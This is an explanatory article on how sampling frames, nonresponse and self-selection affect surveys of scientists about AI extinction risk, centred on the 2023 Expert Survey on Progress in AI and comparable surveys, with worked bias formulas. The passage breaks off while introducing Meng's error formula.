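# Sampling, nonresponse and self-selection in surveys of scientists about AI risk

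## How scientists come to be counted in a survey of AI risk

Surveys of scientists about AI risk ask researchers how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster, up to and including human extinction. Polls of AI experts about the future of their field go back at least to 2009. People cite these surveys in policy debates because nobody can measure the risk directly, and expert opinion is one of the few kinds of evidence available. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace.

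*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 round of this series, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. This result is often repeated as the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The 51% is about 337 of the 661 people who answered a question about humans losing control of advanced AI. (In 2022 the same wording drew only 162 answers.) Other respondents were given one of two other wordings about extinction, and 47% of 1,321 people and 41% of 655 people answered 10% or more. Pooling all three gives about 1,230 people out of 2,637. The organisers started with a list of about 21,800 authors, so "half of AI researchers" means a little under half of the one in eight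 listed authors who answered.

The same 10% was in the news in September 2026 on different grounds. The L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, whose own estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Checking Coxon's claim would take a survey, because it is about what a whole group of people believes.

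### From the population to an answered question

Several things had to happen before a researcher who published a paper in 2022 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main AI conferences, could have her opinion counted in the 2023 survey result. An error could enter at each step.

To be counted, our imaginary author had to belong to the target population, which is the full group the organisers want to describe. When someone quotes a figure for "AI researchers", that group is every AI researcher, including those in companies who never publish. She also had to be on the sampling frame, the actual list from which the organisers invite people. For ESPAI 2023, this was everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six AI venues (five conferences and a journal). She was on it, but a robotics engineer or climate scientist who published only elsewhere was not. If the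 people missing from the frame hold different views from the people on it, the result has a coverage error, which care later in the survey will not remove.

The organisers choose a sample from the frame. A random sample will differ a little from the whole list by chance, which statisticians call sampling error. The "margin of error" in a newspaper poll usually describes only this error. In 2023, AI Impacts tried to invite every author on its list, so its survey had no sampling error.

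The organisers then searched for email addresses in the papers themselves, in other AI publications and elsewhere, and found one for 92% of the names. Another 1,607 addresses bounced or failed. In total, about 3,300 authors could not be reached, more than the number who eventually took part. Addresses printed on papers tend to stop working when people change jobs, so students and others on short contracts may be overrepresented among those authors, though this is a guess.

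Most of the loss of potential respondents came after the organisers had contacted them. The organisers sent most authors an announcement on 10 October 2023 and a private link on 15 October, followed by four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 3,270 people opened the questionnaire, and 492 of them left without answering anything. When an invited person does not take the survey at all, researchers call this unit nonresponse.

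Unit nonresponse does not always distort a survey's results. If thousands of authors delete every survey they receive, whatever its subject, their silence is no evidence of their views on AI. Self-selection, people's own choice to take part, can distort the results when that choice depends on the views the survey measures. An author who deletes the email because she finds talk of extinction silly raises reported concern, as does a colleague who answers because he is frightened. Someone who stays away in despair lowers it. Nonresponse bias is the resulting gap between what the respondents say and what everyone in the sample would have said.

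Finally, the scientist had to answer the particular question. Skipping a question, or leaving the survey before reaching it, is called item nonresponse. ESPAI 2023 had little of it. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,650 finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Counts on single questions are low because the software showed most questions to only a random subset of respondents, to keep the questionnaire short. Not being shown a question does not count as item nonresponse.

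### Three response rates for one survey

The response rate is the share of eligible invited people who answered. It depends partly on how researchers decide who was eligible and what counts as an answer.

ESPAI 2023 counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, for a total of 2,778. That is 12.7% of the roughly 21,800 names on the list, 13.8% of the 20,066 authors for whom the organisers found an address, and 15.0% of the 18,459 with working addresses. Grace and her colleagues report the last figure as the share of "those we contacted".

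The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters in the United States, publishes six standard response rates, numbered RR1 to RR6. Each divides the number of people who took a survey by the number eligible to take it. The odd-numbered rates count only complete questionnaires, and the even-numbered ones add partial questionnaires. RR1 and RR2 count everyone whose eligibility is unknown as eligible, RR3 and RR4 count an estimated number of them, and RR5 and RR6 count none.

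This last complication should hardly arise for a list of authors, because anyone who published at one of the six venues in 2022 was eligible, whether or not their email address still worked. If everyone on the list is counted as eligible, the figure closest to AAPOR's RR2 is 12.7%. Counting only the 2,650 people who finished lowers it to 12.2%, close to RR1. The 15.0% is a fair measure of the share who agreed among those whom an email could reach. Even that group may include people who never saw the email, since an abandoned mailbox or a spam folder accepts mail without bouncing it.

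The gap between 12.7% and 15.0% makes little difference to how far one should trust the survey, because more than four in five of the listed authors are absent at either figure. The gap matters more when comparing two surveys whose organisers used different denominators.

### Who does the choosing

ESPAI 2023 tried to survey everyone on its list. For ESPAI 2022, the organisers collected addresses for authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and wrote to a random half of them because another survey team was to have the other half. Both designs are probability samples, in which everyone on the sampling frame has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen. That chance was 50% in 2022 and effectively 100% in 2023 for anyone whose address could be found.

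That description fits only the people invited. When 83% or 85% of them don't reply, an author's chance of ending up in the data depends mostly on how willing she is to respond, which nobody knows. The random draw is still useful because it prevents the organisers and their friends from choosing who gets asked.

An opt-in panel lacks that protection because its members volunteered or were recruited without random selection. An extreme case is the audience of a public event about AI risk at Harvard University. The organisers asked the audience a question adapted from ESPAI 2023 about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) puts the median answer before the event between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered the original question. The audience had chosen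 to attend, and the paper names self-selection as a likely cause of the gap. It also lists other likely causes: the audience was a different population, the question had an extra qualification and fixed answer ranges, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap self-selection produced.

In a referral sample, participants or organisers pass the invitation on to people they know, so the sample grows through friendships and shared interests. ESPAI used private links partly to prevent this, and it did face some pressure of this kind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions that a handful of people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received their invitations, and in a referral survey those colleagues could have joined without one from the organisers.

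Selection does not necessarily inflate concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on answers about risk is unclear. Some of those optimists will expect AI to go well, while others may worry more because they expect powerful systems soon.

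### Why a large survey can still be wrong

Organisers often advertise the size of their surveys. AI Impacts calls its 2023 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* makes the same claim for the 2024 round, which was smaller. A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question about what worries them most, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes this as the largest international survey to date.

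A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not correct for selection bias. With a true random sample and a result near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 103 people and about 2 points for 2,778. But suppose a list holds 1,000 scientists, of whom 300 are concerned about AI and 700 are not. If 20% of the concerned and 10% of the unconcerned reply, the organisers receive 60 concerned answers and 70 others, and they report that 46% of scientists are concerned, when the true figure is 30%. If they invite 10,000 scientists of the same kind, they receive 600 concerned answers and 700 others, and the result is again 46%. The margin of error falls from about 9 points to about 3, which makes the larger survey look more reliable even though its estimate is still 16 points too high.

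The UCL survey seems to be the one that AI Impacts attributes to O'Donovan and colleagues and describes as 53% larger than ESPAI 2023, with a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts runs ESPAI, so it has an interest in the comparison. If these figures are right, the UCL team invited something like 100,000 people and heard from about 4,250, a lower response rate than ESPAI 2023's.

The table lists the main surveys by date. An asterisk marks fieldwork before 2025, and a dash marks a figure that the source does not give. The totals for the 2016 and 2024 rounds of ESPAI come from AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues supply the counts for four surveys by other teams: Zhang and colleagues on machine-learning authors, Michael and colleagues on computational linguistics researchers, The Generation Lab on computer science professors, and Karger and colleagues on specialists and "superforecasters" (people with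 a record of unusually accurate predictions). The newest entry is a poll by the online publication Cybernews, as reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Frame | Invited | Responded | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016* | Authors at two AI venues | — | 352 | Email to authors |
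| Zhang and colleagues | 2019* | 2018 authors at ICML or NeurIPS | 2,652 | 524 | Invitation to authors |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022* | 2021 authors at NeurIPS or ICML | About 4,300 (implied by the 17% response rate) | 738 | Email to a random half |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022* | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | — (target population 6,323) | 327 | — |
| Karger and colleagues | 2022* | No single list | — | 88 superforecasters, 74 experts | Forecasting tournament |
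| The Generation Lab | 2023* | Computer science professors | — | 216 | — |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023* | 2022 authors at six AI venues | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | Email to every address found |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024* | Authors at top AI venues | — | 1,580 | Email to authors |
| UCL | — (published 2025) | AI researchers in 90+ countries | About 100,000 (implied by the 4% response rate) | Over 4,000 | Similar to ESPAI, according to AI Impacts |
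| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | Authors of AI papers, including preprints | — | 103 | Online |

For six of these ten surveys, the table gives neither a count of invitations nor a response rate. Michael and colleagues heard from 327 of the 6,323 people in the group they wanted to describe. That share, about 5%, is not a response rate, because 6,323 is the size of the group rather than a count of invitations.

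Where response rates are available, they fall as the invitation list grows: 20% of 2,652 people in 2019, 17% of about 4,300 in 2022, 15% of 18,459 in 2023 and 4% of perhaps 100,000 for the UCL survey. Four surveys from different years, with different incentives, are weak evidence of a general pattern, but they are consistent with Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which Grace and colleagues cite. He found a median response rate of 26%, with lower rates for longer invitation lists and an expected rate of about 10% for lists of more than 20,000.

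## Which scientists are on the lists

Even if everyone invited had answered, each of these surveys would describe only the people on its list. How far the result then lies from the truth about the target population depends on how many people the list misses and how different their views are:

coverage error = share of the population missing from the frame × (result among people on the frame − result among people missing from it)

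The result for the whole population is the average of the two groups' results, weighted by group size. Subtracting that average from the frame's result gives the formula above. A positive error means the list overstates concern.

Suppose that a country has 100,000 scientists, of whom 2,000 publish at AI venues, and that 40% of these AI authors are concerned about an AI catastrophe, compared with 20% of the other scientists. A survey team gets answers from all 2,000 authors, and a newspaper reports that 40% of scientists are concerned. The list misses 98% of scientists, so the coverage error is 0.98 × (40 − 20) = 19.6 percentage points, and the true figure is 20.4%. If 55% of the other scientists are concerned instead, the error is 0.98 × (40 − 55) = −14.7 points, and the true figure is 54.7%. The survey gets the same 2,000 answers in both cases, and from those answers alone, a reader could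 conclude only that the true figure lies between 0.8% and 98.8%.

The error is smaller if the newspaper makes the narrower claim that 40% of AI researchers are concerned. If the country has 5,000 AI researchers, the list misses 60% of them. If 35% of those missing are concerned, the error is 0.6 × (40 − 35) = 3 percentage points. So the list can be a reasonable basis for a statement about AI researchers even if it is a very poor one for a statement about scientists in general.

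### Lists of AI researchers

ESPAI 2023 drew its list of researchers from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts describes the first three as the top machine-learning conferences, and the other two as slightly less prestigious but broader in subject. The list leaves out researchers who publish elsewhere or not at all, including most people who study the social effects of AI. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, were missing.

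ESPAI 2022 covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added four venues, and Grace and colleagues found that authors from these held similar opinions to authors from the original two. This is the one direct check on how much the choice of venues matters, and it suggests that the narrower list had not distorted the earlier results much. But the added venues publish much the same kind of work, so the comparison provides little evidence about ethics researchers and none about biologists.

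*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 Pew Research Center report, covers a wider range of experts than ESPAI. Pew could find no existing list of AI experts living in the United States, so it compiled one from authors and speakers at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS and AAAI, both of the ethics conferences that ESPAI omits, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. A lawyer who spoke at the University of Missouri's conference on AI, government policy and law could count as an expert for Pew but not for ESPAI. Pew chose this wider range deliberately, because it counts expertise in the business uses, social impacts and ethics of AI as well as technical knowledge.

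The Pew team identified 8,377 people, found email addresses for 7,933 and ended up with 1,013 respondents, about 13% of those emailed. A screening question removed anyone whose work did not relate "in any way" to AI or machine learning. Pew did not weight the answers, because no population figures exist for this group, and it warns that the results represent only the experts who responded. It still reports a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points, although, like ESPAI 2023, it emailed everyone it could find an address for rather than drawing a random sample.

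The polling company Generation Lab surveyed a much smaller group, computer science professors at 65 of the top 100 US programmes, in July and August 2023 for the news site Axios and Syracuse University. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) puts the number of professors at 213, while Generation Lab's *A.I. Experts Survey* gives 218. A second wave in October reached 216, and Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) repeats the earlier caution that the survey included no experts from outside computer science. It also left out students, company researchers and everyone outside the United States. The list probably includes some scientists outside machine learning, because many computer science professors work on databases, networks or programming languages.

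It is unclear how Generation Lab picked the professors. Its announcement (Generation Lab, 2023) calls them a representative sample, but the *AI Expert Survey* describes "a small pool of the most distinguished voices". Professors chosen for their distinction would not represent professors in general. About one in five in the first wave predicted that AI will "definitely" stay in human control. The rest were split between those who thought it would probably or definitely escape and those who thought it probably would not. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Axios that "human-crushing AI" does not concern most of the smartest voices in the debate. The answers about control can't confirm or refute his claim, because someone may expect AI to escape human control without expecting a disaster.

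For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They defined their target population as everyone with at least two papers at the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years, and counted 6,323 such people. They advertised the survey openly rather than drawing a random sample from those names. They emailed the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), posted on Twitter and in Slack channels, handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and wrote personally to 568 senior authors. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the definition.

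In practice, the sampling frame was whoever saw an advertisement. Twitter brought in 37% of respondents, and the team suspected it was one of the largest sources of bias. People from the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members. People from the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members, and students made up 35% of respondents and 53% of members. These comparisons are rough, because not every ACL member has published two recent papers.

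In that survey, 36% of respondents, and 46% of women, agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war. The 36% is not comparable with the share of ESPAI respondents who gave extinction a 10% chance, because respondents only had to find such a catastrophe plausible to agree with the statement.

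### The UCL survey of arXiv authors

The University College London team compiled the longest list for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They collected 43,325 papers from arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The papers had appeared between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories of artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language, and had 165,226 different authors. The team emailed a random selection of 99,516 of these authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

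The 2026 paper reports the same study as UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Both describe a survey by the same UCL department in summer 2024, with 4,260 responses in the analysis, and the 2026 paper refers readers to the earlier report for the full questionnaire. AI Impacts also criticised this study.

Of the people emailed, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. The team excluded 1,058 completed surveys, a fifth of the 5,318, because the respondents had not clicked "yes" on the consent form. That left 4,260, or 4.3% of those emailed, which is evidently the source of AI Impacts' figure of 4%. The paper does not explain why so many people finished without giving consent, or say whether the team checked for other differences between them and the rest.

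The arXiv list includes scientists and engineers from other fields who apply AI, as well as social scientists who study it. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, 20% said "somewhat", about 5% said "slightly" and 32 people said "not at all". The team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies use it, but 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was available only in English, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

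When the team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team assigned each answer to up to three categories. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. The figure for existential risk is low partly because separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one of these categories.

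The UCL result does not contradict ESPAI's. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still name misinformation as her main worry, because it is already happening.

O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless think that ESPAI's design undermines the value of its findings. They object that it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk, and say the survey's framing excludes other kinds of concern. That last objection goes too far, because ESPAI 2023 also included questions about everyday harms. Grace and colleagues report that more than half of respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The objection to forecasting is more serious, but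 it concerns the value of the answers, so a perfect list of researchers would not remove it.

AI Impacts objects to the UCL survey's low response rate, its exclusion of a fifth of completed surveys, its opaque choice of survey population, and the lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. The 2026 paper largely resolves the opacity by giving the arXiv categories, the dates and the number of authors. The response rate is a fair criticism, but comparing 4% with ESPAI's 15% exaggerates the gap because the two figures count different things. Of the people UCL emailed, 5.3% reached the end of the survey, compared with about 14% of those ESPAI 2023 contacted. The paper does mention reminders, but it describes no comparison between respondents and nonrespondents, and its authors say they assume some self-selection.

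UCL's design is stronger for coverage because its list is over seven times as long as ESPAI's and includes people who have never published at a top conference. ESPAI had a higher response rate, but it sampled a narrower group.

### Who counts as a scientist outside machine learning

Estimating how many scientists these lists miss requires first deciding who belongs in the population. A biologist who trains neural networks to predict the shapes of proteins counts as an AI researcher in the UCL survey if she posts a paper in arXiv's machine-learning category, even though her department, colleagues and research questions are all in biology. Excluding everyone who has written an AI paper would remove her and other biologists with first-hand knowledge of the technology.

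Excluding everyone who uses AI would shrink the population far more. BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI new poll finds* (2026) reports a *Nature* poll in which almost 60% of researchers thought they would fall behind without AI tools. If many of those researchers use the tools, excluding users would leave mainly scientists who avoid AI, some because they distrust it.

A list of authors will probably also miss scientists outside machine learning who never publish, such as some industrial chemists. Suppose that half of a country's chemists never publish. If the survey counts them as scientists, a list of chemistry authors has a missing share of 50%. Excluding them reduces the missing share to zero, but only because the survey then describes just the chemists who publish.

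Doctoral students make up a third of the respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey, and ESPAI invites any student who has a paper at one of its venues. Generation Lab surveyed only professors. Excluding students would make the population smaller and older, and remove many of the people with the longest careers ahead of them in a world with advanced AI. It also seems odd to leave out doctoral students when they do much of the research in many laboratories.

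Statisticians are hard to classify because their discipline overlaps with machine learning. One statistician may design clinical trials while another in the same department proves theorems about learning algorithms and publishes them in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Both count as outside machine learning if scientists are classified by department, but only the first does if they are classified by publications.

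A rule based on a person's main work handles these cases best. It defines a scientist outside machine learning as anyone who does research for a living or for a doctorate, in any natural, social, mathematical or engineering science, and whose main work is not developing AI methods. That includes the biologist, the chemist, the trial statistician and a doctoral student in geology, but not the statistician who works on learning algorithms. But lists of authors and employees rarely record a person's main work, so organisers would have to ask. The overlap between this group and surveyed AI researchers could be large. About 1,000 of the UCL respondents said their job involved AI only somewhat, slightly or not at all, and some of them would probably meet this definition even though the survey counts them as AI researchers.

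### What is known about other disciplines

Three searches in October 2026, two on arXiv and one on the wider web, found no survey of randomly sampled biologists, physicists, chemists or social scientists that included a question about catastrophic AI risk. Three searches are not many, so such a survey may exist.

The searches did find surveys of scientists on other subjects. In the *Nature* poll mentioned above, almost 48% of the 1,907 scientists felt negative about AI, 30% positive and 22% neutral. According to BizPac Review, 63% thought that the risks of using AI tools to help analyse data and scientific literature outweighed the benefits. A scientist could hold either negative view because AI tools make up citations, without ever having thought about extinction. SciPinion, an online platform that polls experts, asked them how optimistic they were that AI would benefit society, which is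 also a question about general attitudes.

Other surveys covered a broad range of scientists but asked about different subjects. The James G. Martin Center's *The Scientific Mind* (2025) revisits a 1988 survey of American scientists about their jobs, politics, ethical problems and relationship with the government. Pew Research Center's *An elaboration of the findings in the AAAS member survey* reports on a representative sample of 3,748 US-based members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a society open to all disciplines. Pew ran that survey in 2014, long before most scientists had reason to hold a view on advanced AI, but it shows that surveying scientists across disciplines is practical.

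Nobody knows whether surveys of AI authors overstate or understate the concern of scientists as a whole about catastrophic risk, because no one has measured how much their views differ from those of other scientists. The surveys leave out close to 100% of scientists, so any difference would bias the results by nearly its full size.

Surveys of AI researchers may understate how much scientists in general fear a catastrophe from AI. People who work on AI chose the field, and many of them depend on it for a living. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey a year earlier. The *Nature* poll suggests that scientists in general may also be less favourable to AI than AI researchers are, although it asked a different question and took place two years later. If people who are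 gloomier about AI in general also fear catastrophe more, the true figure for scientists is higher than the surveys of AI researchers imply.

It is also plausible that AI researchers worry more than other scientists, because they follow the technology closely and may have met the arguments about extinction more often. A soil chemist may never have thought about them. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. If chemists are less likely than AI authors to think it is inevitable, they may also be less likely to have these worries.

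Even among AI researchers, the direction of the bias is a guess. Company researchers are probably underrepresented on lists of authors, and those who answered the UCL survey were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If they are also less worried about catastrophe, surveys based on lists dominated by academics overstate the concern of AI researchers as a group. But a researcher can think that the public worries too much about deepfakes or job losses and too little about extinction.

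## How unequal response changes the result

Even a survey sent to a complete list of people can give a wrong result, because most of them may not respond. In ESPAI 2023, 85% of authors with working addresses did not respond. The size of the error depends on how closely people's willingness to respond is related to their opinions.

Give each author on the list an opinion score, *y*, which is 1 if she is concerned about an AI catastrophe and 0 if she is not. The average of *y* is then the true share of concerned authors. Each author also has a response probability, *r*, which is her chance of answering if invited. An author with a 20% chance is twice as likely to end up in the data as an author with a 10% chance, so on average her opinion counts for twice as much. The survey's result is therefore about

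average of (r × y) ÷ average r

The bias is this result minus the true share, which is the average of *y*. Putting both over the same denominator gives

bias ≈ (average of (r × y) − average r × average y) ÷ average r

Statisticians call the top half of this fraction the covariance of response probability and opinion. It is positive if concerned people are more likely to answer, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if the two are unrelated. So the formula in words is

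nonresponse bias ≈ covariance of response probability and opinion ÷ average response probability

The result is approximate because chance also affects who answers, though this matters little with thousands of respondents.

In the earlier example of 1,000 scientists, 20% of the 300 concerned and 10% of the 700 unconcerned reply, so the average response probability is 0.13. The average of r × y is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, because y is zero for the unconcerned scientists. Subtracting 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.039 leaves a covariance of 0.021, and dividing that by 0.13 gives a bias of 0.16, or 16 percentage points. This matches the earlier count of replies, in which 46% of respondents were concerned, compared with 30% of all the scientists.

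A low response rate does not produce bias by itself. If all 1,000 scientists have the same 4% chance of replying, the covariance is zero, and the organisers can expect about 12 concerned replies and 28 others. That gives 30% concerned, which is the true share. A survey with a high response rate can still be biased. If 90% of the concerned scientists and 45% of the unconcerned reply, the response rate is 58.5%, but the result is again 46%.

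Halving everyone's chance of responding does not change the bias, because it halves both the covariance and the response rate in the denominator. A lower response rate would increase the bias if the covariance stayed the same.

### The response ratio

In both biased examples, concerned scientists were twice as likely to reply as unconcerned ones, so the response ratio, *k*, was 2. To calculate the true share of scientists who are concerned, *p*, from the share of respondents who are concerned, *s*, the only other number needed is *k*.

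The easiest way to see this is to compare the number of concerned people with the number of unconcerned people. If *k* is 3, the survey picks up concerned people at three times the rate of the others, so the ratio of concerned to unconcerned is three times as high among respondents as on the whole list. Dividing by *k* undoes this:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (1 ÷ k) × s ÷ (1 − s)

Solving for *p* gives

p = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s))

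Suppose that 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of extinction, which is close to the lower end of what ESPAI 2023 found. That is 2 concerned respondents for every 3 unconcerned. If *k* is 3, the true ratio is 2 to 9, and the true share is 2 in 11, or about 18%. If *k* is 1/3, so that the unconcerned are three times as likely to answer, the true ratio is 2 to 1 and the true share is about 67%.

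*k* compares only the average response rates of the two groups, so people within each group can differ by any amount in their willingness to respond. For example, some concerned authors may answer every survey and others none.

The table applies the formula to three results that Grace and colleagues report from ESPAI 2023. Two come from a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. All participants received this question and had to divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The third result comes from the question about losing control of advanced AI.

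| Response ratio (k) | True share if 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | True share if 51% gave extinction through loss of control at least 10% | True share if 57.8% gave "extremely bad" at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 65% | 76% | 80% |
| 1/2 | 55% | 68% | 73% |
| 2/3 | 48% | 61% | 67% |
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 41% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 34% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 26% | 31% |

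*k* can differ between the three columns because each uses a different threshold to divide the authors into concerned and unconcerned. Someone who gives extinction a 6% chance counts as concerned in the last column but not in the first.

Unequal response could easily overturn the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. The claim is based on the 51% figure, and the true share falls below half once *k* exceeds 1.04. The weaker claim that at least a quarter of them see such a chance holds on the same question until *k* reaches about 3.1.

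The formula can also be used in reverse to test a sceptic's claim. A sceptic might believe that only 10% of AI authors would give "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. If nonresponse alone explains why 38% of respondents did, concerned authors must have been about 5.5 times as likely to answer as the rest. If the true share is 20%, *k* must be about 2.5, which is easier to believe but still large.

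If *k* stays the same between two rounds of a survey, unequal response distorts the change between them less than it distorts the level in each round. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If *k* was 2 in both years, the true shares were about 32% and 23%, so concern still fell, but by slightly less. If *k* was 1.5 in 2022 and 1 in 2023, the true share was 38% in both years, and the whole drop came from a change in who answered. The organisers changed the list of venues between the two rounds, so *k* may have changed too.

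### What the answers prove without any assumption

The responses set limits on the true share even without a guess at *k*. Suppose that 15 of every 100 authors contacted answer, and 40% of those are concerned. That makes 6 concerned authors, 9 unconcerned ones and 85 whose views are unknown. The true share is 6% if none of the 85 are concerned and 91% if all of them are. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

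The range of possible true values is always as wide as the share who did not answer. If 60 of every 100 had answered, with the same 40% concerned, the true share would lie between 24% and 64%. With 4 in 100 answering, it would lie between about 2% and 98%. So a low response rate makes a large bias possible but does not cause one.

Both ends of the range are very unlikely, because each requires everyone on one side of the argument to have answered, which doesn't happen in surveys of busy researchers. If the true share is 6%, every concerned author answered but only 9 of the 94 unconcerned ones did, which makes *k* more than 10. If it is 91%, every unconcerned author answered but only 6 of the 91 concerned ones did, which makes *k* about 1/15. If *k* is between 1/2 and 2, the range narrows to 25–57%, but that assumption about the nonrespondents needs evidence.

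Counting the respondents who hold a view requires no assumption about people who did not respond. In 2023, 2,704 authors from leading AI venues answered the question about long-run effects, and 38% of them, about 1,030 people, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. This would be enough to rebut the claim that only a handful of AI researchers take the risk seriously, but it does not establish what AI researchers typically think.

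### How much bias the median can take

News reports often give the median instead, saying that the typical AI researcher puts the chance of an outcome like extinction at 5%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, so it is at least 5% as long as half of the group answers 5% or more.

In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were more than about 1.37 times (0.578 ÷ 0.422) as likely to respond as people without it, the true share who hold it is below half.

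A gap of less than five percentage points in response rates could produce ESPAI's result even if the median among all authors with working addresses were on the edge of falling below 5%. Suppose these authors split evenly, with half putting the chance at 5% or more and half below. If 17.3% of the first half and 12.7% of the second half answer, the overall response rate is 15% and 57.8% of the respondents are in the first half, as in ESPAI.

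The median seems more stable than this because so many answers are probably exactly 5%. Nearly 20% of respondents gave a figure of at least 5% but less than 10%. The published results do not show how many chose exactly 5%, but most of this group probably did, because people like round numbers. If so, there are many identical answers in the middle of the distribution, and unequal response can change which respondent is in the middle without changing the median.

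If all of those respondents answered exactly 5%, the median stays at 5% for any *k* between about 0.61 and 1.37. (This assumes *k* is the same whether the line between concerned and unconcerned falls just below or just above 5%.) Below 0.61, more than half of all authors would have answered 10% or more, so the median would jump to at least 10%. Above 1.37, it would drop to an answer below 5%, perhaps 2% or 1%. Two surveys could therefore both report a median of 5% despite quite different amounts of bias, and a small further change in who answers could then more than halve the figure.

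Rounding is a separate problem. Someone who thinks the chance is small but not negligible may answer 5% without having compared it with 3% or 4%. If two in five of the respondents who answered between 5% and 10% would have said 4% or less after thinking about it, the share answering 5% or more would fall to just under half. The median would then be below 5% even if *k* were 1.

The break-even ratio is also lower for researchers who have been in their field longer. Grace and colleagues found that 51.4% of participants with at least ten years in their current field gave 5% or more, so for this group a *k* of 1.06 is enough to bring the median below 5%. Among those with at least twenty years, the share was 48.0%, so the uncorrected median was already below 5%.

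The mean shifts gradually as *k* changes, with no such tipping point. In 2023 the mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9%. Suppose that the 62% of respondents who gave less than 10% put the chance at 2% on average. The other 38% must then have averaged about 20%. If this more worried group was twice as likely to answer, it makes up 23% of the authors, and the true mean is about 6%.

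### Why thousands of answers can be worth 70

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, turned the covariance formula into an exact one. He replaced each person's chance of answering with what she actually did, 1 if she is in the data and 0 if not. The error of a survey's average is then

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

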